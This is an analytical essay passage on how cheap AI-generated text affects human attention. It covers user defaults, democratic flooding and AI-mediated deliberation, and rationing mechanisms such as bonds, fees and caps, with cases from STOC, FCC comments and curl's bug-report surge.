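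This is consistent with the user-choice view. OpenAI calls a default the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference, and an assistant that guesses what this user would ask for is still deferring to the user. For the fan-oven question, it would probably give the same two-sentence answer that someone who wants to spare users' attention would recommend. The two views lead to different answers if users like long answers more than they benefit from them, because a developer who defers to users would keep the answers long.

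Defaults influence what people do even when they are easy to change. Sunstein and Thaler note that employees are more likely to participate in a pension plan when they are enrolled automatically, even though they can opt out. Many users will probably never ask for a different length, so in practice the developer's guess will determine how much they read. Users will have much say only if they know they can change the length and the assistant remembers their choice.

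### When people regret what they read

Someone who chooses to read celebrity gossip until two in the morning may still wish they had gone to bed. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting to keep reading, from second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. In a passage that Brown quotes, Frankfurt describes people who fail to follow the desires they endorse on reflection as estranged from themselves. If that is right, giving people whatever they ask for in the moment does not always respect their will.

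People's behavior can be a poor guide to what they endorse. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) cites a study that found that customers of a DVD rental service watched films in a different order from the one in which they queued them. It also reports that users of content platforms express regret. Wojtowicz and colleagues concede that their measure has this problem too, because it infers what people value from how they behave.

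*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, or make value judgements and personal decisions for them. Severe cases of each kind turned up in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm were rated favourably more often than the baseline. Some users who had sent messages that Claude wrote for them later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The study did not measure regret about time spent reading, so it supports only the general point that people sometimes approve of exchanges they later regret. *Who's in Charge?* also notes that users may simply have a lasting wish to defer.

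The assistant still shouldn't act on its own theory of what users want deep down. Sharma and colleagues themselves warn that an AI may disempower users if it replaces their value judgements with its own, even with good intentions. Second-order desires can also favour reading more, since someone who keeps asking for summaries may wish they were the kind of person who finished the book.

The user-choice view can accept second-order desires that the user has expressed. Brown recommends systems that users can control and that explain their recommendations. Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) describes a dashboard where people can set quiet hours or schedule a suggestion to take a break. The company calls both "reminders of your own preferences", and users can dismiss them, so what a user wants in the moment can override the limit they set earlier. A lock that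 the user could not undo for several hours would give priority to the earlier decision, but it would still be the user's choice if they had asked for it.

Users can also benefit from a warning about a regret they haven't thought of. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, puts more weight on understanding people's intentions and values where their instructions don't say what to do. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a passage from the new document that allows a model to point out that the user might regret sending an angry email. But the model must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. By the same rule, an assistant may ask whether someone with an exam tomorrow really wants forty pages, but if they say yes, it should write them.

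### Readers who are not the user

The employee who sends a memo to 40 colleagues has agreed to spend their own time on it but has no obvious authority to spend the colleagues' time. In the terms of *Push and Pull*, the employee pulls text from the assistant and then pushes it to the colleagues. The charge of paternalism doesn't apply if the assistant suggests a shorter memo for the colleagues' sake, because it isn't acting only for the employee's good.

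This reply uses the view's own principle. If each person decides how to use their own attention, the employee can't consent on the colleagues' behalf. Someone who holds the view therefore has to accept the objection and should say that each reader, not only the user, decides how much to read.

At work, an employer can often decide on behalf of the other readers. Wojtowicz and colleagues observe that many office workers in effect rent their attention to an employer. The employer could then instruct its assistant to keep internal memos under 600 words, and OpenAI's chain of command would let it do so when it sets up the product. The assistant could also tell the employee how much of the colleagues' time the memo will take. Both measures leave the decision with people, which is the core of the view. An assistant that decided for itself how much the colleagues' time was worth, and shortened the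 memo against the employee's instructions, would be doing what OpenAI warned against in March. When the readers are strangers who never agreed to receive anything, the assistant may have nobody to ask, and the principle that readers decide for themselves gives it little guidance on how much to send them.

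## The view that public attention is a resource democracy depends on

A town council deciding whether to close a library has time to read only so many letters. If one resident sends hundreds, other residents may lose their chance to be heard. On the democratic view, the attention of voters, councils and parliaments belongs to the whole public. Wasting it can harm people who neither asked for a text nor had to read it.

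### What deliberation asks of citizens

Deliberative democrats hold that a decision is legitimate when citizens can exchange and weigh the reasons for and against it, as well as vote. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) traces this tradition from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas to the political theorist Jane Mansbridge. *Deliberation as a condition for meaningful participation in health and healthcare research* explains that, for Habermas, people reason by questioning claims, asking for reasons and revising their interpretations together. If residents vote 60% to 40% to close the library, a deliberative democrat also wants to know whether the majority heard the minority's reasons before voting.

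The political scientist Robert Dahl included "enlightened understanding" among the criteria for democracy, meaning that citizens must have equal and effective opportunities to learn about policies and their likely consequences, within reasonable limits of time. In *On Democracy*, Dahl (2015) adds that free expression includes a right to hear other people as well as a right to be heard. Being free to speak to people who have no time to listen is therefore only part of free expression as Dahl describes it.

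Mansbridge and colleagues argued in 2012 that people should judge deliberation across a whole system, including parliaments, newspapers, protests and everyday talk. A one-sided campaign may be poor deliberation and still help the system by making others notice a neglected group. This view is less demanding for each citizen, since nobody has to follow every issue. But arguments still have to get from one part of the system to another, so someone in each part needs time to notice them.

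### Dahl's arithmetic

Dahl shows how quickly speaking time runs out as a group grows. If ten committee members speak for ten minutes each, the meeting lasts an hour and 40 minutes. If 10,000 citizens do the same, it lasts 100,000 minutes, or about 208 eight-hour days. Electing representatives doesn't solve the problem. A member of the US House of Representatives who gave ten minutes to each of 400,000 adults in a district would need more than 20 years. Dahl concludes that the more citizens a democracy has, the less they can participate directly and the more they must delegate.

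Having people write instead of speak would save only part of this time. Ten minutes of speech is roughly 1,500 words, which take a little over six minutes to read at average speed, so one person would still need about 131 eight-hour days to read all 10,000 contributions.

Dahl warned against taking the numbers too literally, because most people don't want to speak and much discussion happens outside meetings. In a study he cites of Vermont town meetings, peak attendance averaged 139 people, and about 45 of them spoke in just under four hours. Vlahos, in *Why Millions Can Deliberate*, objects that the real limit is how societies organise time, since they treat democracy as "an after-hours activity". More free time would help only up to a point, because even a paid 40-hour week for public affairs each year would fit only 240 ten-minute speeches.

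AI assistants weaken one of Dahl's reasons for caution. Some people stay quiet at meetings because they have stage fright or feel they know too little, and an assistant can write a competent statement for any of them. This helps people whom nobody has heard before. But if all 139 people at the Vermont meeting brought a five-minute statement, hearing them all would take more than 11 hours.

### How flooding silences people

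Suppose 1,000 residents each write one letter about the library, and a councillor reads 100 of them at random. Each resident has a one in ten chance of being read. Then one resident gets an assistant to write 9,000 more letters under invented names. The councillor still reads 100, but about 90 of them now come from that resident. Everyone else is still as free to write as before, but their chance of being read falls to one in a hundred.

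The legal scholar Tim Wu argues in *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?* (2018) that overwhelming listeners' attention can work as a form of censorship. American free speech law took shape in the 1920s, when judges assumed that few people would speak publicly, that listeners had plenty of time and that the main danger was a government punishing speakers. Wu argues that speech is now plentiful and attention is scarce. Someone who wants to silence a critic can therefore bury the critic's words under other material, a tactic known as flooding or "reverse censorship". One respondent to Wu, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, observed that "Pamphleteers are buried in the crowd, not arrested." Flooding may even work better than an arrest, which draws attention to what the critic said.

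Wu's main evidence comes from China. The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year. In the passages Wu quotes, they report that the government avoids arguing with its critics and tries to change the subject, mostly by posting praise for China and the Communist Party's revolutionary history. A rule against false claims would not apply to many of these comments, because praise meant to distract people can be true.

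Wu mentions efforts by as many as two million paid posters. If their comments average 50 words, they write about 30 billion tokens a year, which a language model could now produce for around $3,000 at the lowest prices mentioned earlier and $750,000 at the highest. Creating accounts that look real would cost extra.

How well flooding works is harder to determine. The 448 million figure counts government posts, not the people who missed a dissenting view because of them. China also censors directly, so the effect of flooding alone is difficult to isolate.

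Wu suggests courts may have to allow more laws that protect listeners. In another reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the legal scholar Geoffrey Stone agreed that the threats are serious but rejected the suggestion that the First Amendment is obsolete. Caution is warranted because a government that could restrict speech because there is too much of it might restrict its critics first.

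### Protecting a shared information environment

In *Protect Information Systems to Preserve Attention*, Mark Andrejevic argues more broadly that the scarcity of public attention could justify protecting the shared information environment from being swamped by automated content, much as governments once justified regulating broadcasters because there were only a few channels. This protection would matter even if nobody swamped that environment on purpose. People who spend every evening watching shows that AI has customised for them might live in "a consumers' paradise", but Andrejevic calls it "a citizen's nightmare" because democracy needs people to attend to public matters.

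Andrejevic is concerned with collective attention, the limited set of matters that a public or an institution can consider together at one time. If 10,000 residents each spend an hour reading about a different subject, they still can't discuss any of those subjects with each other. Someone who holds the user-choice view may see nothing wrong with this, since each resident read what they wanted.

The comparison with broadcasting is imperfect, because two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, whereas a customised show takes up only its own viewer's time. It works better for places that many people must share, such as a council's inbox or a newspaper's letters page. Andrejevic's short essay also does not specify what a regulator should prohibit.

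Andrejevic rejects the idea of letting software follow politics for people, because he thinks it cannot substitute for citizenship. The physicist César Hidalgo, for example, has suggested giving each citizen an agent that infers their political preferences and acts on them. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a similar platform where AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. Its designers argue that AI mediators alone are not enough, because participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Enríquez and colleagues want AI to make information easier to get, but not to shorten the work of understanding other people's views, because people change their minds by doing that work.

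### Using AI to condense many voices

The same technology can reduce how much people have to read. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested this with 5,734 people in the UK. They built a mediator called the Habermas Machine from Chinchilla, a language model that is now several generations old. It worked as follows:

1. Each member of a group of about five privately wrote an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
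2. One model wrote many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them.
3. The system combined the predicted rankings as if they were ballots and showed the group the leading statements, which the members then ranked themselves.
4. Members criticised the winning statement, the machine wrote revised versions, and the members ranked those.

A round took about 15 minutes. In 75 of the groups, one person acted as a human mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the others liked most. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, and their statements averaged 105 words, compared with 126 for the machine's. Participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length.

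The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side, and that gap grew by about eight points. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change in other groups whose members only read each other's opinions. But views also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the cause may be mediation in general, whether by a person or a machine. The machine did not check facts, so a group could agree on something false.

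The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who were representative of the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change.

The experiment provides little evidence about saving attention. Opinions averaged 65 words, so reading the other four took about a minute, and participants who ranked several statements probably spent longer reading those. The savings would come with larger groups. In a group of 1,000, reading everyone else's opinion would take about four and a half hours, compared with half a minute for a 126-word statement.

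No group in the 2024 study was that large. A follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), proposes dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a common statement for each table, and then combining the tables in two further rounds. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. The follow-up warns that a statement meant to please a very large group might have little substance. It would also be hard to check that the statement reflects opinions people gave.

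Other trials use AI to improve discussion without condensing it. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues gave one person in a chat about a divisive policy an assistant that suggested how to phrase messages. The other person reported a better conversation, and neither changed their position on the policy. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people discussed a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, in groups of three. Before the discussion, some reflected on their views with an AI, some reflected unaided and others watched an irrelevant video. Enríquez and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, an AI that asked people to set out the arguments for their views, without adding any information, made their positions less extreme. This kind of reflection takes more of people's attention.

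*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 German participants were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The participants were not shown any AI output, so their views might change with experience. Governments are already using AI to consult the public. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) draws on 50 cases from 22 countries. One of the most common uses in these cases is finding patterns in large numbers of public comments.

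### What happens to minority views

Condensing 1,000 opinions means leaving out most of the words, and an unusual opinion is easy to lose. The Habermas Machine did fairly well at keeping minority opinions. The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and by Tessler and colleagues' measure, its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 after the critiques. Outside raters saw no significant difference between the machine and the human mediators in whether they included the minority view. Still, majorities grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and minorities in only 20% to 26%.

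Summaries that cover more opinions look worse. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models and scored from 0 to 1 how well a summary of 1,000 opinions captured each person's view. On tariffs, scores were up to 0.08 lower for people who thought most Americans disagreed with them than for everyone else. On an open question about how AI changes life, the gap was about 0.02. When the researchers split people at random, it was at most 0.002. The best and worst models differed by 0.07 in their overall scores. A model trained on human ratings did the scoring and agreed only moderately with people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but almost every comparison showed a gap in the same direction.

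The two studies measured different things, but part of the contrast may be due to the critiques, which let a dissenter in a group of five object to the draft. The people whose opinions went into the larger summaries had no chance to reply.

Having an AI speak for a dissenter can also backfire. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with 96 people in 24 groups, each with three senior members and one junior member who held the minority view. When an AI posted its own counterarguments to the majority, the junior members were more satisfied. When it paraphrased their private messages and mixed them with its own points to hide their source, they participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. A companion paper, *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026),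 explains that this method protected the dissenters' identity, but the group discounted the messages as AI-generated.

Some critics think deliberation should not aim for common ground. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, because Habermas himself did not want to steer discussion towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues answer that people can endorse a statement that records a disagreement fairly. That is reasonable, but a system that rewards endorsement will still tend to favour wording that few people object to.

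### Politics as a contest

Other critics doubt that politics is mainly an exchange of reasons. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe describes it as a struggle between opponents whose conflicts discussion cannot remove. Michael Walzer has pointed out that much legitimate political activity, such as organising, demonstrating, lobbying and campaigning, aims to win. A march of 50,000 people contains few arguments but shows how many people care. On this view, 10,000 near-identical letters are not a waste of attention, because their number also shows how many people care.

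Dahl's work supports part of this. He considered parties and interest groups necessary and inevitable in a large republic, because any group that organises gains an advantage and its rivals will organise too. AI could make that contest fairer. A property developer can already pay lawyers and publicists to write to the council every week, and an assistant would let a tenants' association with no staff write just as often.

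This is a strong reason not to treat high-volume advocacy as abuse. If 10,000 residents each ask an assistant for a letter and mean what it says, they are using it as citizens should. But the number of letters is informative only if it reflects how many people are behind them, so someone who sends 9,000 letters under invented names destroys the signal that matters on the contest view. A petition with 10,000 real signatures would also convey the same numbers in about a minute of reading.

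A contest for attention can also crowd out people who aren't in it. Suppose two campaigns send 500 letters each, another 100 residents write independently, and a councillor reads 110 letters at random. About ten will come from the independent residents. If both campaigns use AI to send ten times as many letters, neither gains an advantage, but the councillor will read only about one independent letter.

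### What an assistant would owe the public

The other views do not fully account for this harm. The user who wants 9,000 letters benefits from them, and the councillor spends the same time and attention reading 100 letters either way. The harm falls on the residents whose letters go unread, who are neither users nor readers. The democratic view would therefore require an assistant to consider how a request affects other people's chances of being heard, even when doing so does not benefit the user.

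In the clearest cases, the assistant should refuse to make one person look like many. Ordinary honesty already supports this, because messages sent under invented names deceive the councillor who receives them. The democratic view can also give a reason for concern when nobody is deceived. Suppose a think tank asks for 300 accurate, signed articles to send to 300 local newspapers in the same week. Each editor can say no and each reader sees only one, but together the articles may displace 300 local writers. A deliberative democrat would count that against the request, while someone who sees politics as a contest would call it good campaigning.

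The assistant usually can't tell how crowded those pages are or who else would have filled them, so it has weak grounds for refusing. It could mention the concern and then write the articles. Its response should depend on the volume of text and where it is going, and never on which side the user supports, because otherwise its developer would be deciding which opinions the public hears.

The duty also applies when an assistant summarizes. A council officer who asks for one paragraph on 1,000 residents' opinions may not care about the 30 who object for an unusual reason. The assistant should include their objection anyway and say how many people raised it. The addition takes about ten seconds to read, and the 30 may have no other way of reaching the council.

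## The view that rules, fees and filters should do the rationing

A sender usually pays nothing for the attention a message takes from other people. The employee's memo cost about four cents to write, but the 200 minutes 40 colleagues spent reading it were worth $100 at $30 an hour. Economists call this an external cost because it falls on people who had no say in the decision. Their usual remedy is to change what the decision costs, as cities do when they charge drivers to enter a crowded centre. People who apply that remedy to text want the institutions that receive it, such as journals, patent offices, software projects and regulators, to decide how much comes in and on what terms.

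### Senders can switch models

Suppose 100 people write to a planning office, and their assistants persuade each of them to send no more than ten letters. The office gets at most 1,000. Then one person downloads a model that anyone can run without restrictions and sends 10,000. The office now has about 11 times as much to read, even though the other 99 assistants still persuade their users to stop at ten.

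An assistant also can't tell whether the planning office received five letters that day or 5,000, but the office can count them. And a developer whose model discouraged repeated messages might lose customers to one whose model didn't.

This argument is strongest for people who mean to flood an inbox. Most people who send colleagues padded memos or other low-quality AI text are probably careless, and they are unlikely to switch models because theirs suggested a shorter draft. So a model that takes readers' time into account could still prevent much of the everyday waste, but it can't protect an inbox that anyone can write to.

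### How effort used to ration messages

In *A Theory of Rationing by Waiting* (1974), the economist Yoram Barzel analysed what happens when someone gives away a scarce good or sells it for less than people would pay. The queue grows until the time the last person spends waiting is worth about as much to them as the good. Suppose free concert tickets are worth $60 each to people who value their time at $20 an hour. They will queue for up to three hours, and a wait that long uses up everything they gain from the ticket. Nobody else benefits from those hours, and people who put a low value on their time do best.

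Attention is a free good of this kind, and the effort of writing used to ration it as a queue would. A job applicant who needed two hours to write a good cover letter sent one only to employers who seemed worth it. Unlike standing in line, the effort also helped employers judge applicants, because those who fitted the job had more reason to make it.

Two studies of online freelance platforms suggest that this signal has weakened as applications have become easier to write. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert measured how closely each application on Freelancer.com matched the job posting. Employers valued tailored applications highly before language models arrived, but not afterwards. Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written applications carried no information about ability. Compared with the market before language models, employers hired the most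 able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), by Jingyi Cui, Gabriel Dias and Justin Ye, examined a platform that gave applicants a tool for writing cover letters. Applicants with access to the tool got more callbacks, but the correlation between how well a letter matched the job and whether the applicant got a callback fell by 51%. Employers relied more on work histories.

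The 19% and 14% figures come from a simulation of the extreme case, not a measurement of what has happened to workers. The shift to work histories is a bad sign for newcomers, who don't have one. This shift resembles Kuhle's prediction that readers of scientific papers will fall back on the author's reputation.

People who want institutions to ration text conclude that someone has to deliberately restore a burden on senders. They disagree about whether senders should have to spend computing power, money or time.

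### Making the sender's computer work

Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed an early version for email in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992). It later became known as proof-of-work:

1. The sender's computer combines the message, the recipient's address and the date into a puzzle.
2. It spends several seconds solving the puzzle and attaches the answer to the email.
3. The recipient's computer checks the answer almost instantly and rejects any email without a valid one.

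The puzzle depends on the recipient, so a sender can't reuse one answer for a whole mailing list. If each puzzle takes ten seconds, one processor can send only 8,640 emails a day.

But at five cents an hour for a processor, 10,000 such puzzles cost only about $1.40. Making each email cost ten cents would take two hours of computing, which is unreasonable for someone who wants to email their dentist. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives this as the general reason proof-of-work fails, since an amount of computing that legitimate senders can manage is negligible to an attacker with more computing power. The money spent on electricity also doesn't compensate the reader.

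### Bonds that the reader can keep

Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed a refundable payment in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (2006). When a stranger writes, the recipient's mail system requires a bond whose amount the recipient has set. Once the sender puts the money in escrow, the system delivers the message. After reading it, the recipient either returns the bond or keeps it. People on the recipient's list of known contacts don't need to post one.

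A sender who thinks only about money will post the bond if

v > (1 − p) × b

Here v is the value to the sender of being read, b is the bond, and p is the chance that the recipient returns the bond.

Suppose the maintainers of a software project require a refundable $10 bond with every report. A careful researcher who values being read at $5 and has a 95% chance of a refund expects to lose 50 cents, so the report is worth sending. A bulk sender who values each reading at 50 cents and has a 5% chance of a refund expects to lose $9.50 per report. To send 1,000 reports, the bulk sender would have to put up $10,000 and would expect to lose $9,500 of it for attention they value at $500. If a bad report still wastes ten minutes of a maintainer's time, worth $5 at $30 an hour, the forfeited $10 more than covers it.

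Loder and colleagues argued that a bond can do better than even a perfect filter. A filter that protects the recipient would block a message that costs them $5 to read, even if having it read is worth $20 to the sender. If the sender instead posts a $10 bond that the recipient keeps, the message gets through, and the sender gains $10 and the recipient $5.

The bond deters uncertain people as well as dishonest ones. A first-time reporter who also values being read at $5, but sees only an even chance of a refund, has nothing to gain by writing. A greedy recipient can keep every bond, and the only deterrent is that good senders will stop writing. Bonds also require a payment system that both sides use, and email providers never widely adopted them.

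### Fees and caps

Patent offices already charge for examiners' attention. According to Naito, the European Patent Office adds a fee for each claim after the fifteenth and each page after the thirty-fifth. A study of more than 200,000 European applications found that examination took longer when there were more claims. After the office introduced its fees for excess claims in 2008, applicants used fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Where offices charged for claims but barely charged for length, specifications kept getting longer for two decades. Applicants evidently cut whatever they are charged for, which may not be what takes the examiner's time.

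A cap limits how much each person can send, whatever they can pay. The preprint server arXiv began limiting people to two submissions a month in 2026, Naito reports. A cap works only if the institution knows who people are, because otherwise someone who reaches the limit can open another account. It may also be challenged in court. In 2007, the US Patent and Trademark Office adopted a rule that let applicants make only 25 claims as of right, but applicants sued and the office rescinded it in 2009.

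### Letting an AI read first

Recipients can also have an AI sort what arrives, without restricting senders. The AI can discard junk, group duplicates and show a person only what remains. Simon would have approved, since such a system takes in more information than it puts out.

A filter that was adequate before text became easy to produce may not be afterwards, even if senders never learn to fool it. Suppose 1,000 messages arrive, of which 100 are worth reading, and the filter passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The person then reads 90 of each. If the number of bad messages increases tenfold, to 9,000, the filter passes 900 of them along with the 90 good ones, so only one message in 11 is worth reading. To restore the even split, the filter would have to pass only 1% of the bad messages while still passing 90% of the good ones.

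### A proposal to ration without judging content

Naito's proposal, published in August 2026, combines several of these methods. It covers fields such as patent examination and peer review, where anyone can submit, errors can be severe, no mechanical test settles what is correct and an accountable person has to approve the result. In those fields, reviewers can do their job properly only if

V × L ≤ C

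where V is the number of submissions in a period, L is the reviewing time each one needs and C is the reviewing time available. If the load grows by a steady percentage and capacity by a steady amount, the load eventually wins. At 30% growth a year, doubling an otherwise fixed capacity delays that by only 2.6 years.

Naito wants to limit the load without anyone deciding which submissions are good. Human judgement would use up the time that the limit is meant to save, and an AI judge can make mistakes that applicants learn to exploit. The system would work as follows:

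1. Software counts features such as pages, claims and references, and divides each count by the usual figure for the field, preferably from before generative AI. It treats any result below one as one, then multiplies the results into a score, with weights that the institution estimates from its own records.
2. Each verified person gets an allowance. Submissions within it that have an ordinary score go straight into the queue.
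3. Any other submission needs a further payment, which a verified person makes in time. Naito's example is waiting at an office, for longer if the score is higher.
4. Reviewers work a fixed number of hours, such as 100 a week between them, and carry over whatever they don't finish.

A patent application with twice the usual length, three times the usual number of claims and half the usual number of references scores 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 if every weight is one. If the threshold is 2 and the base wait is two hours, the applicant waits six hours.

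The proposal's main strength is that counting pages can't favour an opinion, which matters most if a government runs the system. The proposal also makes overload visible, because an office that runs out of reviewing time has to show a queue. Today, its examiners may quietly read less carefully instead.

There is little evidence that the system would work. Nobody has tested the combined score against real reviewing times. In Naito's simulation, the full system delayed overload for a median of three years longer than hiring and training alone, and did better in 91% of runs. But when the score removed only half the load at first and applicants learned to beat it within five years, the system delayed overload longer in 20% of runs, while hiring and training alone did so in 31%. Naito thinks applicants might learn to beat the score within one or two years. The cap on submissions per verified person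 and the limit on reviewers' hours are more robust, and an institution could adopt both without the score.

Waiting is the weakest part of the proposal, for the reason Barzel gave. If an applicant whose time is worth $30 an hour waits six hours, the applicant loses $180 worth of time and the reviewers get none of it. A $180 fee could pay for six hours of reviewing at the same wage. Naito rejects fees because one high enough to affect rich applicants would shut out many others. But rich applicants can pay other people to wait, as Naito acknowledges. In one of the paper's examples, a submission worth 10,000 to an applicant whose time costs 30 an hour would still be worth making unless the base wait exceeded 166 hours. Naito presents waiting only as proof that a system can meet the proposal's requirements, and hopes someone will find a less burdensome method.

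### STOC 2027

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying out several of these measures. Its organisers write in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The 2025 and 2026 conferences each received about 800 submissions. The organisers thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. Other conferences were growing too. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

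STOC limits each author to five submissions, but the public list it posted in November 2026 has 1,665 papers, about twice as many as before. If each paper had three readers from the 99-member committee, each member would have about 50 papers to read, compared with 24 if there were 800 submissions.

The cap may have helped, since nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. But a limit of five per person affects only people who would have sent more than five, so it doesn't limit growth from new authors or from authors who used to send one paper and now send three. Naito's simulation assumes that a cap will hold submissions to twice their initial level, but in practice the total also depends on how many people submit.

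The more interesting rule requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to prepare slides, but an author has to appear and give the talk. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn, so the committee may end up with fewer than 1,665 papers. Watching every video would take about 700 hours, but reviewers don't have to watch any. Authors therefore always have to spend time on the video, while reviewers spend time on it only when it is useful, which is the reverse of what happens with text that takes little effort to produce.

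Reviewers may also reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits, which is hard on a nervous speaker with a correct proof. The organisers can reply that a conference exists partly to help people learn from talks. Reviewers also see authors' names, which encourages authors to stand behind their work but may bring back the preference for famous names that Huber and colleagues found.

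STOC's organisers use AI as well. For 2027, reviewers may use language models to help check papers if the authors consent. STOC's *Experimental Program* describes an experiment in which authors could get feedback on drafts from a tool based on Google's Gemini model before the 2026 deadline. An author who finds an error that way saves the committee from looking for it.

### Comments to regulators

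Federal agencies in the United States generally have to invite public comments before they adopt a rule, and respond to significant points. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments for $4.2 million, or roughly 49 cents each. A 19-year-old student on the other side submitted 7.7 million under invented names.

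None of this required a modern language model. If each comment had carried a one-dollar fee, the student would have owed $7.7 million and presumably given up. The companies might still have paid, since their bill would only have tripled to about $12.7 million. Every ordinary citizen would also have had to pay a dollar to comment to their own government.

Checking identities would have been more useful against invented names, though some people have good reasons to comment anonymously. Agencies can also use software to group near-identical comments, as the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommended in 2021. But a language model can phrase each comment differently, so the software has to compare arguments as well as wording.

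In June 2025, the board of Southern California's air-quality regulator voted 7 to 5 against rules meant to reduce use of gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, which sells an AI-powered advocacy platform. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that the regulator's staff had contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and at least three said they hadn't written. Those replies are enough to justify checking. But many of the comments may have come from people who fully agreed with them, and the replies don't show how many were false or whether the comments changed the vote.

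An agency therefore needs the distinct arguments in the comments and an accurate count of the people behind each one. If 20,000 comments contain 40 distinct arguments, an official could read a 200-word version of each in about 33 minutes. The agency would still have to verify the count separately, because that can't be done by summarizing the comments.

### When the reports are good

The curl project maintains a free data-transfer program with billions of installations. The project used to pay rewards, known as bug bounties, to people who found security flaws. In 2025 it began to receive many AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. Early in 2026, seven submissions arrived within 16 hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions*.

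Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, tried milder rules before the project stopped paying for reports on February 1. According to the Linux news site LWN, he added a form asking whether reporters had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Public shaming worked a little, but banned users could return the next day with new accounts.

The bad reports then largely disappeared, but the total number of reports rose. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the recent rate at about double that of 2025, with 15% to 16% of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities, a share as high as before AI. Ending the bounty probably discouraged people who were gambling on a payout. AI models were also improving at the time, so the bounty's end may not explain much of the change in quality.

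Accurate reports can be more work than bad ones. Stenberg writes in his October 2026 slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, that each report takes hours to days to assess, and that better reports take longer. His weekly update of October 24 records several days that month when curl received about ten new reports a day. At four hours each, a day's reports would take 40 hours, a full working week for one person. The security team had seven members a year earlier.

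Some of Stenberg's readers suggested ignoring anything from an AI. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, replied that the reports are "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy", and that ignoring a real flaw leaves curl's users vulnerable. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains that dismissing minor flaws would not work either, because if curl refuses to give a real vulnerability an entry in the public catalogue of flaws, the reporter can appeal and someone else will issue it.

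Curl tried the strictest possible cap by refusing all vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes the maintainers' relief as they went back to reviewing features they had neglected. Paying support customers kept their usual service. The maintainers expected a backlog in August, but Stenberg's update of August 8, 2026 shows that only seven reports came in the first week. The closure therefore did more than delay reports by a month, though it didn't prevent the surge in October.

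Since late October, curl has asked people to report minor and moderate flaws in public. This does not reduce the work, but it lets more people share it. By November 21, curl had merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, a record. In an update that day, Stenberg linked the new policy to newcomers finding more ways to help. Many of these newcomers use AI too, and Stenberg was spending more time reviewing their contributions.

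A scan that curl requested from Anthropic shows why a bond would not have helped much. The company's automated service sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email, with reproductions and, in many cases, suggested fixes. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and considered 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about. If the project had demanded $10 per report and refunded it for anything real, Anthropic would have lost only $40, because most of the reports were worth the maintainers' attention. If it had refunded only confirmed vulnerabilities, Anthropic would have lost $400, which matters to a student but not to a large AI company.

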